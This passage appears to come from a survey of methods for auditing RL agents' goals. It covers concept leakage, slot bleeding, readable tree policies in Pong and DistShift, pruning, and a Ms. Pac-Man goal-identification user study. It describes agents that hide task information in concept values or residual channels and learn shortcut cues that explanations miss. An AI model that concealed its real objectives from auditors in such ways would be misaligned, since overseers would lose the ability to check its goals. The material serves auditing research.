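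There is also a gap in the concepts-task score itself. A unit that has lost some information about its own concept and gained some about the wall colour can score zero, because the loss and the gain cancel in the subtraction. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, avoid this by holding the true concepts fixed:

$$I(y;\hat c\mid c)=H(y\mid c)-H(y\mid \hat c,c)$$

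In this formula, c and ĉ stand for all the concepts together. To estimate the quantity, one trains a classifier to predict y from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true and predicted values combined. If the second classifier does better, the predicted values contain information about y that the true concepts lack. An auditor could do the same with an agent's actions in place of y. On artificial data with a known amount of leakage, the estimate generally fell as leakage decreased. But it was unsteady and sometimes negative, which is impossible for the true quantity.

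The two groups disagree about whether rounding prevents leakage. Parisini and colleagues say that models with yes-or-no concept values cannot leak by design if the concept predictor and the final classifier are trained separately. Makonnen and colleagues cite earlier work in which yes-or-no values still leaked, though less. Both claims can be true if the concept predictor in the leaking models was also trained on the task, because it could then encode other information in a pattern of errors across many yes-or-no concepts. Rounding would remove the leak in the coin example, since 6.00 and 6.04 both become 6.

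### Why missing concepts cause leakage

Training rewards a network for leaking extra information about the input through its concept values when the concepts don't contain everything the task requires. The amount missing is I(Y;X|C), the information about the right answer Y that the input X provides beyond the concepts C. If this is zero, leaking more of the input can't improve the answers. If it is large, any change to the concept values that conveys some of the missing information will raise the training score, and changing a value by 0.04 will hardly affect the penalty for wrong concept predictions.

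Parisini and colleagues illustrate the danger with a system that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy. Its concepts describe features of the tumour seen under the microscope, such as its grade, but the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. A network could learn to encode signs of spread in the value for "grade". If a doctor then corrected the grade, the recommendation would change for reasons unrelated to the grade.

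The researchers removed a large share of the concepts from five datasets, which lowered the best accuracy a classifier could reach from the true concepts from about 100% to between 65.5% and 84%. They then trained models with low, medium and high weights on predicting the concepts correctly, and found more leakage with the shortened lists in 14 of 15 comparisons. A high weight reduced leakage but did not eliminate it.

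Making the final step too simple had a similar effect. When the researchers used a linear classifier for nonlinear tasks, leakage rose in seven of nine comparisons. This is a problem for readable policies, because keeping the final step easy to follow can push the complexity into the concept values. The risk arises when the concepts and the decision are trained together. A tree distilled afterwards from fixed, code-based features can't alter those features.

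The object list that SCoBots use has a gap of this sort, since it contains no maze for Ms. Pacman. Its values come from the game's memory and have no spare decimals to store the maze in, so the policy has to do without it or reconstruct it from the values it gets. Since the walls of a given maze don't move, a policy could learn that turning left helps at certain coordinates, and its rules would then refer to coordinates where a reader would expect them to refer to walls. If the same agent learned its concepts from pixels, training would favour storing the missing walls in the concept values. If it had a residual channel, the walls could be stored there without changing any concept value. The list is equally incomplete in all three cases, but the auditor has to look for the missing information in a different place in each.

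Designers can check for such a gap before building anything. Parisini and colleagues recommend training several classifiers on the true concepts, from a simple linear one to more flexible ones. If even the most flexible one does badly, the list of concepts is probably incomplete. For an agent, the equivalent is to train a policy on true concept values alone and measure how far it falls short of one that sees the whole screen.

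### Training units to hold less

Almudévar and colleagues try to remove leakage during training. Their Minimal Concept Bottleneck Model keeps the usual two aims, which are to predict the task label from all the units and each concept from its own unit. It adds a penalty for anything in a unit that its concept can't account for. For one training example, the model maximises

$$\log q(y\mid z)+\beta\sum_j\log q(c_j\mid z_j)-\gamma\sum_j D_{KL}\big(p(z_j\mid x)\,\|\,q(z_j\mid c_j)\big)$$

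The first term rewards correct task predictions and the second rewards correct concept predictions. In the third, p is the distribution of the unit's value given the whole input x, and q is the best guess at that value given only the true concept. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. It is zero when the rest of the input makes no difference to the unit's value. The constants β and γ weight the second and third terms.

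Under the bell-shaped distributions that the researchers assume, the penalty reduces to the squared distance between the unit's value and a target set by the concept. In the coin example, the grey-room and brown-room values for six tiles would share one target, so the gap of 0.04 between them would be penalized. The method also adds random noise to each unit, which makes tiny differences unreliable for passing on information.

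The table compares standard concept bottlenecks with the strictest version of the minimal model. The concept list leaves out some features that could help with the task. "Unlisted information" is the share of uncertainty about those features that the units removed, beyond what the true concepts already revealed.

| Dataset | Unlisted information, standard | Unlisted information, minimal | Task accuracy, standard | Task accuracy, minimal |
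|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (simple scenes) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (simple scenes) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

On the simple scenes, the penalty removed all the leaked information and task accuracy collapsed, which shows that the standard models had got most of their answers from information outside their concepts. On CIFAR-10, the penalty removed almost none of it. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal remains hard on highly varied images and suspect that it depends on the capacity of the underlying network. Concept accuracy hardly changed on any dataset, so it could not be used to tell which models were leaking.

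An auditor should worry that, with a milder penalty on Shapes3D, task accuracy was still 100% even though measured leakage was only 2.5%. Models that use only yes-or-no concept values scored about 30% on this task, so the model with the milder penalty must have used other information. The leakage test measured information about floor and wall colour, but the task was to name an object's shape. The most likely explanation is that the units still encoded shape, which the test didn't cover.

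Standard models also kept information irrelevant to the task. On the two sets of simple scenes, their representations reduced uncertainty about irrelevant features by 7.4% and 20.6%, while the minimal model's didn't reduce it at all. Leakage can therefore occur even when no concept is missing, though a missing concept is a strong cause of it. Even irrelevant information deserves attention in a goal audit, because a feature that doesn't matter on the training levels may matter later.

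### Replacing predicted values with true ones

When a simulator can supply the true concept values, an auditor can test a finished policy without estimating information quantities. The auditor runs the agent normally, then again while replacing every concept value with the true one at every step, and compares the behaviour. In the invented coin game, 6.04 would become 6, and the agent would start collecting coins in brown rooms.

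Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, ran this test on a team of agents in Clean Up, a game about clearing pollution and collecting apples. Each agent's concepts included the positions and orientations of the agents, the nearest pollution and the nearest apple. The concept predictor and the policy had trained together, so the agents could have stored extra information in the concepts. Over 100 test runs with each policy, using true values in place of the predicted ones lowered the average reward very slightly. Grupen concludes that some leakage exists but that the agents mostly learned to estimate the concepts faithfully.

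This is the most direct evidence that concept values in a trained multi-agent policy can nearly match their labels, although it comes from one game and one outcome measure. Average reward can miss a change in an agent's goal. For example, overwriting a value could make a CoinRun agent pursue the coin instead of the wall without changing its reward on ordinary levels. An auditor should also record how often overwriting changes the chosen action, and in which situations.

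A large change also needs careful interpretation. The part of the network that chooses actions may perform poorly with true values because it never received an exact 0 or 1 in training, though Parisini and colleagues treat such poor performance as sure evidence of leakage. Almudévar and colleagues describe a common workaround for yes-or-no concepts, using the 5th and 95th percentiles of the unit's usual values instead. They object that this ignores how the values are distributed between those points.

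An unchanged or improved score proves even less, especially when there is a residual channel. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, trained image classifiers with such a channel and swapped values in three ways. On the CUB bird pictures, a model with an ordinary residual channel identified 79% of birds correctly. It depended almost entirely on that channel, even though giving it the true concepts raised its accuracy to 93%. Its accuracy was still 75% with concept values from a random other picture, but only 4% with a random picture's residual. The model didn't need the residual channel, since the true concepts were enough to identify 99% of the birds.

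The group tried several remedies for *residual-channel leakage*, in which the channel duplicates what the concepts contain. Reducing the correlation between the channel and the concepts helped a little. Penalising their mutual information, which also captures nonlinear relationships, helped much more. Accuracy with random concepts fell to 19%, so the model now relied on its concepts, while accuracy with a random residual rose to 44%. Normal accuracy fell by 3 percentage points. On another dataset, where the concepts were too noisy to be useful, the same penalty had less effect, and accuracy with random concepts was still 54%.

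Parisini and colleagues found another way a model can pass the true-value test while leaking. A concept embedding model stores two vectors for each concept, one for "yes" and one for "no", and designers usually expose it to corrections during training. On two of five datasets, the vector that matched the truth contained more information about the final answer than the other did, so supplying the true concept also gave the model a hint about the answer. Such models can also do well with few concepts, since removing up to 90% of them from the bird dataset left accuracy essentially unchanged.

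Auditors should therefore run both the true-value test and the two random swaps on an agent. If the agent behaves much the same with random concepts, its named concepts explain little of its behavior, however accurate they are.

### When slots hold the wrong things

Even before anyone labels it, a slot that should contain one object can also take in some of the background, a fault known as *bleeding*. In CoinRun, a "coin" slot that spread to the right could include part of the end wall. The policy might then respond to the wall even though every attention map showed it attending to the coin slot.

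Kim, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Shepherding Slots to Objects*, trained slot attention ten times on the same simple scenes, changing only the random seed. They scored how well the slots' grouping of pixels matched the true objects. The average score was 97.1 out of 100 (standard deviation 1.6) without the background, but 63.0 (standard deviation 42.1) with it. So some runs separated objects from the background cleanly and others failed almost completely, but the usual score, which omits the background, didn't show the difference.

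The group attributes the fault in these scenes to the plain background, which contains so little information that every slot can easily hold a piece of it. When objects are more complicated, the slots sometimes divide the image into stripes instead. A stripe can cut an object in two, and then no single slot contains the whole object whose position an auditor wants to read.

Kim and colleagues' remedy smooths the attention maps and guides slots towards likely object positions, which it learns from the centre points of some objects in a tenth of the training images. On the simple scenes, it raised the score with the background from 63.0 to 90.3 and cut the standard deviation to 4.3. On the dataset where stripes were common, the score rose from 19.6 to 67.9, but the standard deviation was still 22.6. An auditor therefore can't assume that a check on one trained network applies to the next, even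 if the code and data are identical.

Two slots can also describe the same thing. *When Attention Collapses* (Houba, 2026) studies this in overlapping signals, where each part of the input contains several sources. Every slot receives the full input, with no record of what the other slots already represent, so several slots represent the strongest source and none represent the weaker ones. In mixtures of real sounds, at least two active slots peaked at the same place in 29% of cases with standard slot attention.

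Houba's solution is to process the slots one at a time and give every part of the input a weight e, which starts at 1. When a slot pays attention α to that part, the weight shrinks:

$$e\leftarrow e\,(1-\alpha)$$

If the first slot gives a part of the signal an attention of 0.8, only 0.2 of that part's weight remains for the next slot. This weighting reduced the overlap on the sound mixtures from 29% to 5%. Processing the slots one at a time without the weights produced overlap in 93% of cases.

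Objects in ordinary game images mostly occupy separate areas, and Houba expects standard slot attention to work there. The result matters more for agents that use sound or other blended signals. Duplication can mislead an auditor who blanks the "coin" slot and sees no change in behaviour. The auditor might conclude that the agent ignores the coin, even though a second slot still supplies information about it.

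An auditor can check for these faults by overlaying each slot's area on a sample of frames, scoring the match with the background included, and looking for objects that have two slots or none. Testing only whether a predictor can read the coin's position from a slot would miss bleeding, because the predicted position can still be correct, just as 6.04 still rounds to 6.

### Should auditors tolerate some leakage?

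So far leakage has appeared only as a fault. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that trying to eliminate it is a mistake. Concept lists are nearly always incomplete in practice, so a model without leakage will be inaccurate, and few people will use it. The better aim is *benign leakage*, which meets two conditions. The additional information R should cover what the concepts C lack,

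$$I(Y;R\mid C)\approx I(Y;X\mid C)$$

and the information about each concept should stay in a known part of the model, so that people can correct the concept without disturbing the rest.

To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a penalty for wrong answers when all the concepts have their true values. One demonstration uses the CUB bird dataset with only 22 of its 112 concepts. A classifier without leakage identified 47.6% of the birds. A second classifier, with 500 additional unlabelled values, identified 73.3%, predicted the concepts almost as well as the first, and improved further when people supplied the true ones. Both classifiers used a linear final step, so their five largest weights for each species could be compared. On average they shared 4.31 of the five, close to the 4.45 shared by two leak-free classifiers that differed only in random seed. Without the penalty, the overlap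 was 2.01.

Espinosa Zarlenga concludes from this that a partial explanation is still useful, much as experts' own explanations are. Espinosa Zarlenga also concludes that the claim that leakage makes models "uninterpretable" usually can't be tested, because the people who make it don't define the word, and the leaky model looks as good as the other model by the common measures.

This argument is persuasive for many uses of a classifier. A radiologist may reasonably prefer an accurate system that explains part of its answer to a transparent one that is wrong half the time. The complaint about vague definitions is also fair. But a goal audit has a testable definition, which is that the named concepts should let a reader predict what the agent will do when the candidate goals lead to different behaviour. One can therefore test whether leakage makes those predictions worse.

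Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that an incomplete list of concepts can't fully explain a model's predictions, even if the model has no leakage. This confuses explaining a bird's species with explaining the model's answer. The 22 concepts can't fully explain why a bird belongs to its species, but they fully determine the answers, including the wrong ones, of a model that receives nothing else. An auditor wants to explain the agent's decisions, so a policy that follows entirely from its named concepts is easier to audit than one that doesn't, even if only the second is competent.

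The comparison of weights offers limited reassurance, because hundreds of small weights on unlabelled values can together outweigh five large ones. Those values are the obvious source of the 26 additional percentage points. So two models can have nearly identical lists of most important concepts and still decide many cases differently.

Espinosa Zarlenga discusses shortcut learning only briefly in the paper, accepting that the concern is legitimate but setting it aside because shortcuts affect neural networks in general, not only concept models. That is reasonable for a paper about concept models, but a goal audit can't set shortcuts aside. Suppose a CoinRun agent has named concepts for the coin, the enemies and the gaps, and an unlabelled channel that carries information about the end wall. The partial explanation would be right about every jump and every enemy, but it would omit the wall,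 the one object that distinguishes the agent's goal from the intended one, and nobody would notice the omission on the training levels.

The defence's condition that concept information should stay in a known place is useful advice for auditors. If an agent needs information beyond its named concepts to perform, that information is better kept in a separate channel than in the decimals of "distance to coin", because an auditor can replace the channel's contents and count how many decisions change. If many do, the auditor can't tell what the agent is pursuing from the named concepts alone, even if each one is accurate.

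## Reading the policy to form a hypothesis about its goal

Once the labels have passed their checks, an auditor can read the policy. In a decision tree, the natural place to start is a *decision path*, the series of conditions that leads from the top of the tree to an action in one state. The path doesn't include a goal, so the auditor has to work out what outcome following it tends to bring about, and then which other goals would fit the same path.

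In MountainCar, a standard exercise, a car with a weak engine must swing back and forth in a valley to reach a hilltop. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) trained a decision tree on this task in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*. The tree's main rule is to accelerate in the direction the car is already moving, which builds up speed until the car can reach the top. But the hilltop isn't part of the rule, and a car whose goal was only to go fast could follow it too. People interpret the rule as a way of reaching the hilltop because they already know the task.

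In two published cases, one from Pong and one from a small grid with lava, researchers formed a hypothesis by reading a tree and then tested it.

### Pong

In Pong, the agent moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, and scores when the ball gets past the opponent's paddle. Delfosse and colleagues first trained their SCoBots, which choose actions from named objects and relations, without guidance about which objects matter. The agents won comfortably. When the researchers traced the decision path for one position, they found that the action depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles, which suggested that the agent was largely ignoring the ball.

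An agent that always followed this rule would keep its paddle level with the opponent's. That sounds like a poor way to return a ball, so the researchers looked more closely at the opponent, and found that the game makes it follow the ball's height with a small delay. To measure how closely, they let an agent play at random for 100,000 frames and recorded both heights every 10 frames. The Pearson correlation was 0.996 and the Spearman rank correlation 0.995. In ordinary play, therefore,

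$$y_{\text{own}}-y_{\text{opponent}}\approx y_{\text{own}}-y_{\text{ball}}$$

where each y is a height on the screen. "Stay level with the opponent" and "stay level with the ball" lead to nearly the same movements, and someone who only watched the agent win couldn't tell which rule it was following. (The correlation is probably somewhat lower in a good agent's own games, since it wins points by sending the ball where the opponent can't follow.)

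To separate the two rules, the group used two altered versions of the game. In one, the opponent is invisible but still plays. In the other, it stops moving after returning the ball, so its height no longer shows where the ball is going. With the invisible opponent, all the agents trained on ordinary Pong did no better than random play, including the SCoBots, the pixel agents, and pixel agents trained with a different algorithm.

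The pixel agents' failure was surprising because importance maps, which mark the influential parts of an image, had highlighted both paddles and the ball. Delfosse and colleagues conclude that such maps may not reflect an agent's real reasons. A milder reading is that the maps were ambiguous. They correctly showed that the opponent influenced these agents, but a good player also has reason to watch the opponent in order to aim past it. The tree was more specific because it showed which two quantities the agent compared.

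Importance maps differ even among good Pong agents. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) describes a pixel agent that beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time. As the ball approached, the agent's map highlighted little besides its own paddle, and not even the ball. The paper attributes this to the ball and the opponent moving so predictably that the agent hardly needs to attend to them from frame to frame. An auditor with this map might suspect that the agent had memorised the game, and would have little reason to try hiding the opponent.

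To fix the problem, the researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained new SCoBots, which scored about as well on ordinary Pong as the old ones. The new agents could also play against an invisible opponent, using steep shots that the opponent has trouble catching. In a separate experiment, the researchers added a reward for keeping the paddle close to the ball, alongside the existing reward for winning points. Agents trained this way didn't rely on the opponent either.

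### What the tree added in Pong

The object-centric representation made the shortcut visible but didn't prevent it. The SCoBots had the ball's exact position in their state and still learned the same shortcut as the pixel agents. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the agents relied on the opponent's paddle because the ball flickers on the screen. This explanation fits the pixel agents better than the SCoBots, whose object list comes from the game's memory rather than the screen.

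*Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had already raised this problem, which Delfosse and colleagues call "previously unknown". It used a custom version of Pong with two opponents. One tracked the ball at all times, as the Atari opponent does, and the other tracked it only while it was approaching and otherwise moved at random. Agents often won with the full 21 points against the constant tracker after about 6,000 rounds of training, but the baseline agent never scored above 15 against the partial tracker, even after 10,000 rounds. The 2021 paper suggests that agents trained against a constant tracker generalise poorly because they use the opponent's paddle as an extra clue to the ball's position.

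So an auditor can suspect this shortcut without a readable policy, by thinking about the opponent and changing its behavior. Reading the tree turned a general suspicion into a specific comparison that anyone could test. How much that helps a typical auditor is unknown, because the system's own designers read the tree and no second group looked for the fault using only the pixel agents.

A single path is also weak evidence about a whole tree, because it shows only which conditions decided the action in one position, and other branches could still use the ball. The claim that the agent depended on the opponent therefore rests mainly on the tests in the two altered games. The game with the invisible opponent is harder to interpret, since hiding a paddle gives the agent a kind of state it has never seen, and it might play badly for that reason alone. The game where the opponent stops moving is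 a cleaner test, because every object stays on the screen and only the correlation breaks.

Delfosse and colleagues describe the fault as goal misalignment and compare it to CoinRun. The evidence better supports the explanation that the agents relied on a wrong cue. The CoinRun agent kept its skills when the coin moved, whereas the Pong agents fell to the level of random play. To show that an agent's goal was to stay level with the opponent, one would have to freeze the opponent and find that the agent keeps its paddle at the opponent's height while the ball goes past. A recording of the paddle positions could establish this, but scores alone can't.

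### DistShift

The second case is DistShift, the lava grid in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* that Marton and colleagues had described earlier. It belongs to MiniGrid, a collection of small grid-worlds, and was built to test whether agents can cope when the layout changes. In training, the target stays in the top right corner and the lava never moves.

Marton and colleagues trained their agent with SYMPOL, a method that adjusts a decision tree directly during reinforcement learning. The agent could see only a 3 × 3 block of squares, and each condition in the tree checked whether a particular object, such as a wall or lava, was in a particular square. The tree earned an average reward of 0.939, close to a neural network's 0.951.

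The researchers read the tree and found that it did two things. It kept an empty square on the agent's left, which in this grid meant following the wall, and it stopped the agent from stepping into lava. It had no rule for getting around lava. These rules were enough for the one training layout, but the researchers predicted that they would fail elsewhere.

They then placed the target and the lava at random, and showed the results move by move for two layouts. In one, the agent followed the wall and got stuck at the lava. In the other, the agent reached a point where the square on its left contained the target, but it walked past and again got stuck at the lava. Because the target had been within reach, the lava alone doesn't explain this second failure.

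Training on random layouts produced a new tree that solved both. Marton and colleagues print it as a short program with seven conditions:

- If the target is immediately to the left or right, turn towards it.
- Otherwise, if there is a wall two squares ahead, check the square diagonally ahead to the right. If the target is there, move forward, unless there is lava immediately to the right, in which case turn left. If the target isn't there, move forward if it is directly ahead and turn left if not.
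- If there is no wall two squares ahead, move forward, unless there is lava directly ahead, in which case turn right.

A reader can see from this program not only that the repair worked, but also that the target affects the agent's choices only when it is in one of four neighbouring squares. Everywhere else, the agent walks straight on until it meets a wall or lava, so it comes across the target rather than heading for it. The agent also moves forward without checking the square ahead for lava when the target is diagonally ahead to the right, a wall is two squares ahead, and the square to the right is free of lava. If a random layout can put lava in the square ahead, the agent will walk into it. Marton and colleagues don't discuss this gap, and someone running random tests could easily miss it if the arrangement is rare.

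### Why DistShift was an easy case

The tree was readable largely because the agent had a small view. The researchers chose this view so that they could draw the tree clearly, and it keeps the number of possible conditions low. It also prevents the agent from seeing the target from most of the grid, which makes following a wall a reasonable strategy. An agent that saw the whole grid might have learned something else, perhaps to head for the top right corner, and its tree might have been much harder to read. The case shows that people can follow a small tree over nine squares, but it is little evidence about whether they could follow a tree over a full list of objects.

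As in Pong, the people reading the policy had designed the method. They had also picked an environment built to reveal this kind of failure, so they knew what to look for. Marton and colleagues argue that, without a readable tree, finding the fault would require external tools or complex test cases. But they tested the agent by moving the target and the lava, which is the obvious thing to try in a grid where neither has ever moved. They report that agents without readable policies failed in the same way, so the test would have exposed those agents too. The tree in Pong more plausibly saved work, because hiding the opponent is a less obvious experiment.

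It is unclear whether following the wall was the agent's goal. DistShift comes closer to goal misgeneralization than Pong does, because the agent kept walking competently while ignoring the target. But it ended up stuck beside the lava, and it is hard to name a worthwhile task that this behaviour performs well. "Keep an empty square on the left" describes a habit at least as well as it describes an outcome. The two trees exposed rules that worked for the wrong reasons, but neither case clearly shows an agent with a different final goal.

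### When the tree is a copy

The DistShift tree was the trained policy itself, whereas the Pong tree was a copy that Delfosse and colleagues distilled from a trained neural network. In the simplest form of distillation, the trained network plays a number of episodes, a program records each state and the action the network chose, and a standard algorithm fits a decision tree to these examples. The tree is usually much smaller than the network, so it can't reproduce every choice. One wrong action may also lead to a state that the network never visited, for which the tree has no examples.

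SYMPOL avoids the copying step. Each branch of its tree compares one feature of the state with a threshold:

$$\text{split}(s)=\big\lfloor \sigma(s_i-\tau)\big\rceil$$

Here sᵢ is the feature and τ is the threshold. The function σ converts their difference into a number between 0 and 1, and the outer brackets round it to 0 or 1, which determines the branch. Rounding normally makes this kind of training impossible, because a tiny change in τ almost never changes the rounded result, so the algorithm has no information about which way to adjust τ. SYMPOL rounds when the agent acts but ignores the rounding when it calculates adjustments. The policy is therefore an ordinary decision tree throughout training. A neural network estimates future rewards during training but isn't used to choose actions afterward.

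To compare the methods, Marton and colleagues measured how much reward was lost between the policy that had trained and the policy that people would read. They used Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by their typical spread:

$$d=\frac{\bar{R}_{\text{trained}}-\bar{R}_{\text{read}}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

Values above 0.8 count as large. The table gives averages over five control problems and the rewards on two of them, LunarLander (landing a spacecraft) and Pendulum (balancing a pole upright). Higher rewards are better, so negative rewards are better when they are closer to zero.

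| Policy | Cohen's d | Average number of nodes | LunarLander | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYMPOL tree | −0.019 | 50.5 | −57 | −323 |
| Distilled tree, up to 5 levels | 3.449 | 60.3 | −197 | −1,251 |
| Distilled tree, up to 8 levels | 2.527 | 291.6 | −150 | −854 |
| Neural network | 0.306 | – | 241 | −191 |

The averages exaggerate the contrast a little. Pendulum alone, with a d of 13.12, accounts for about three quarters of the total for the smaller distilled trees. Their average on the other four problems is about 1.0, which is still a large effect. On MountainCar, the distilled trees did slightly better than the network. SYMPOL's average of −0.019 combines −1.035 on MountainCar with values between 0 and 0.47 elsewhere. The SYMPOL tree that people read is identical to the one that was trained, so these differences can only come from the conditions under which the group measured the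 rewards.

Training a tree directly with SYMPOL avoids the loss from converting a network into a tree, but the resulting policy may be weak, which Cohen's d doesn't measure. On LunarLander, the SYMPOL tree scored −57 and the neural network scored 241. Someone who needs a capable agent may end up using a network anyway, and could then only read an imperfect copy of it or not read the policy at all.

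Distillation doesn't always reduce reward. On DistShift, the distilled trees scored 0.952 and 0.954, slightly more than the network they imitated and more than the SYMPOL tree. Marton and colleagues warn that a distilled tree might not show what the policy really does, but the rewards in their own example give no sign of this.

Reward is the wrong thing to compare in a goal audit, because a copy can match the network's reward while relying on a different cue. In the Pong games that a network plays, the opponent's height and the ball's height are nearly interchangeable, so a distilled tree that uses the opponent's height will match the network's recorded actions about as well as one that uses the ball's. Agreement on ordinary games therefore can't show whether the network relies on the ball while the tree compares the two paddles, or the reverse.

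An auditor can avoid part of this problem by checking which policy will run. If it is the distilled tree, its rules are the ones the agent follows, and the only loss is in performance. If it is the network, every hypothesis from the tree needs to be tested on the network, ideally in states where the candidate cues are no longer correlated. Making the opponent invisible provided such a test in Pong.

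### How large a tree can people read?

Decision trees that copy a policy faithfully tend to be big. According to Marton and colleagues, the original version of VIPER, the distillation algorithm that SCoBots use, produces trees with around 1,000 nodes and is meant for systematic verification by computers, not for people to read. SYMPOL's trees averaged about 50 nodes, from 23 on MountainCar to 79 on Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up a jointed arm. These averages exclude DistShift and the other grid-worlds, where simplifying the trees automatically would have required additional rules.

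Even a tree of 50 or 60 nodes takes some patience to read. Marton and colleagues show one with 59 nodes for the pole-balancing game CartPole. The main logic is near the top and concerns the pole's angle and speed. Many of the lower branches depend on the cart's position, which the agent doesn't need to solve the task. A reader can understand how the agent balances the pole without these branches, but an auditor can't be sure they're safe to skip, because a branch that does nothing useful in training might determine the agent's actions in a new situation.

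Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, try to make large trees readable by cutting them down step by step. They begin with distilled trees of up to 1,024 leaves, the end points where the tree selects an action. Some of these copies are already poor. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, the network earned 8,898 and the tree 5,023. Their most successful method counts how often the agent visits each node, removes the least-visited ones and runs the policy again. It accepts cut number i only if the new reward is at least

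$$R_{\min,i}=\min\big(\max(R_{i-1}-\Delta,\ \Phi),\ R_{\text{base}}-\Delta\big)$$

Rᵢ₋₁ is the reward after the previous cut, Δ is the largest drop allowed in one step, and Φ is an absolute floor. The last term, based on the original tree's reward, stops one lucky run from making the next requirement too strict. If a cut fails, the method divides the batch of nodes in half and tries each half separately. It records every accepted cut and its effect on reward, so a reader can trace how the original tree was reduced to the small one.

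On a version of LunarLander, this reduced a tree from 1,024 leaves to 32 while the average reward fell from 236.5 to 206.4. The reward did not fall steadily as the tree shrank, and was only 137.9 at 116 leaves. Scores varied a great deal between episodes, so the exact order of these figures means little. Still, a person could print a tree with 32 leaves on a page and check it.

Pruning this way can mislead a goal audit, because it removes branches that the agent seldom reaches in training. Suppose a CoinRun tree has a branch for turning back when the coin is behind the agent. If the coin is always at the end of the level during training, the agent would never reach that branch, and removing it wouldn't change the reward. The pruned tree would then look like the policy of an agent that ignores the coin, even if the original would have gone back for it. Pruning can also remove evidence of a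 wrong goal that appears only in unusual states. An auditor who reads a pruned tree should therefore either deploy that same tree or examine the original before drawing conclusions about the original.

Another way to get fewer rules is to write them at a higher level. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* compares two sets of rules for Seaquest, a game in which a submarine fights enemies, rescues divers and surfaces for oxygen. In an earlier system, the rules choose individual actions. That system needed 16 rules with 46 conditions, and checked an average of 23.56 conditions per decision. In the new system, the rules choose between three skills, such as surfacing or rescuing divers, and one version uses 4 rules with 4 conditions and makes 3 checks per decision.

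The comparison isn't quite fair, because it leaves out the complexity of the neural networks that carry out the skills. In the most readable version, a language model or a person writes the rules before training, so reading them shows what the designers wanted the agent to do. A goal audit has to determine whether the network for "rescue divers" learned to rescue divers or learned something that merely coincided with it in training, and the rules don't show this.

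The evidence that these policies are readable consists of counts of conditions or leaves. The Seaquest comparison measures its number of conditions against the estimate that people can keep about seven items in mind, and leaves testing with human readers to future work. Ringer and Tokic count leaves, and acknowledge that they measured interpretability only through such proxies. They point out that a larger tree with clear attributes may be easier to read than a smaller one, and that only controlled user studies can settle whether pruning helps.

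## How well people identify an agent's goal from explanations

In a *goal identification* test, people who did not build an agent see an explanation of its behaviour and must say which of several known goals it was trained on. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, carried out the most direct version so far. (XRL stands for explainable reinforcement learning, a field in which, according to a survey they cite, only 16 of 74 papers included a user study.)

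### Four goals in Ms. Pac-Man

In Ms. Pac-Man, the player eats dots in a maze while ghosts give chase. Eating an energy pill turns the ghosts blue for a short time, during which the player can eat them too. Towers and colleagues trained a separate agent from pixels on each of four reward functions:

- *Eat dots*: +1 for each dot.
- *Eat energy pills and ghosts*: +1 for each pill and each blue ghost.
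- *Survive*: +0.5 for every time step the agent stays alive.
- *Lose a life*: −0.5 for every time step the agent stays alive, so it does best by dying quickly.

They included the last goal to see whether people could recognise an aim that no human player would have.

The 100 participants, recruited online, first had to pass a basic comprehension check. Each question showed one moment in a game, with an explanation of the agent's behaviour at that point. Participants chose one of the four goals and rated their confidence. Everyone answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation, which gave 400 answers per kind.

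| Explanation | What participants saw | Correct goal | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar play | A video of the agent playing on from a similar moment in its training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Reward forecast | Text and a chart of the rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Next action | A sentence describing the agent's next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
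| Importance map | An image highlighting what most influences the next action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Guessing would get 25% of the answers right on average. With the videos, 44 participants got at least three of their four questions right. With each of the other explanations, between 5 and 9 did, and about 5 would have done so by guessing.

### Which goals people confused

The videos worked best for the agent that ate pills and ghosts, whose goal participants identified 69.3% of the time. They worked worst for the dot-eating agent, at 40.5%. Participants mistook it for the pill-and-ghost agent more often (46 answers) than they identified it correctly (41), which is understandable because an agent on its way to a pill eats the dots in its path. For the agent that tried to lose a life, 45 answers out of 100 were correct, 28 were pills and ghosts, and 21 were survival. Towers and colleagues conclude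 that the videos work least well where the strategies overlap.

With the reward forecast, participants identified the life-losing agent 50.5% of the time and did little better than chance on the other three. Only that agent's forecast contained negative rewards, so participants could identify it from the minus sign alone. To distinguish the others, they had to work out which goal would produce rewards of a given size and frequency.

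With the next-action sentences, participants correctly identified the surviving agent's goal 46.5% of the time, but some of this success came from their tendency to answer "survive" whichever agent they saw. Across all the agents, they chose "survive" 144 times and "eat pills and ghosts" only 59 times. When the agent had one of the other three goals, they still chose "survive" about a third of the time. Towers and colleagues suspect that people prefer to believe an agent is trying to stay alive or eat dots, but say this needs more research.

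Importance maps misled people, whose most common answer was wrong for all four agents. They most often mistook the dot-eater for the pill-and-ghost agent, the pill-and-ghost agent for the survivor, the survivor for the pill-and-ghost agent, and the life-loser for the dot-eater. A map can correctly mark the features that influence a network and still mislead a reader who associates those features with a different goal.

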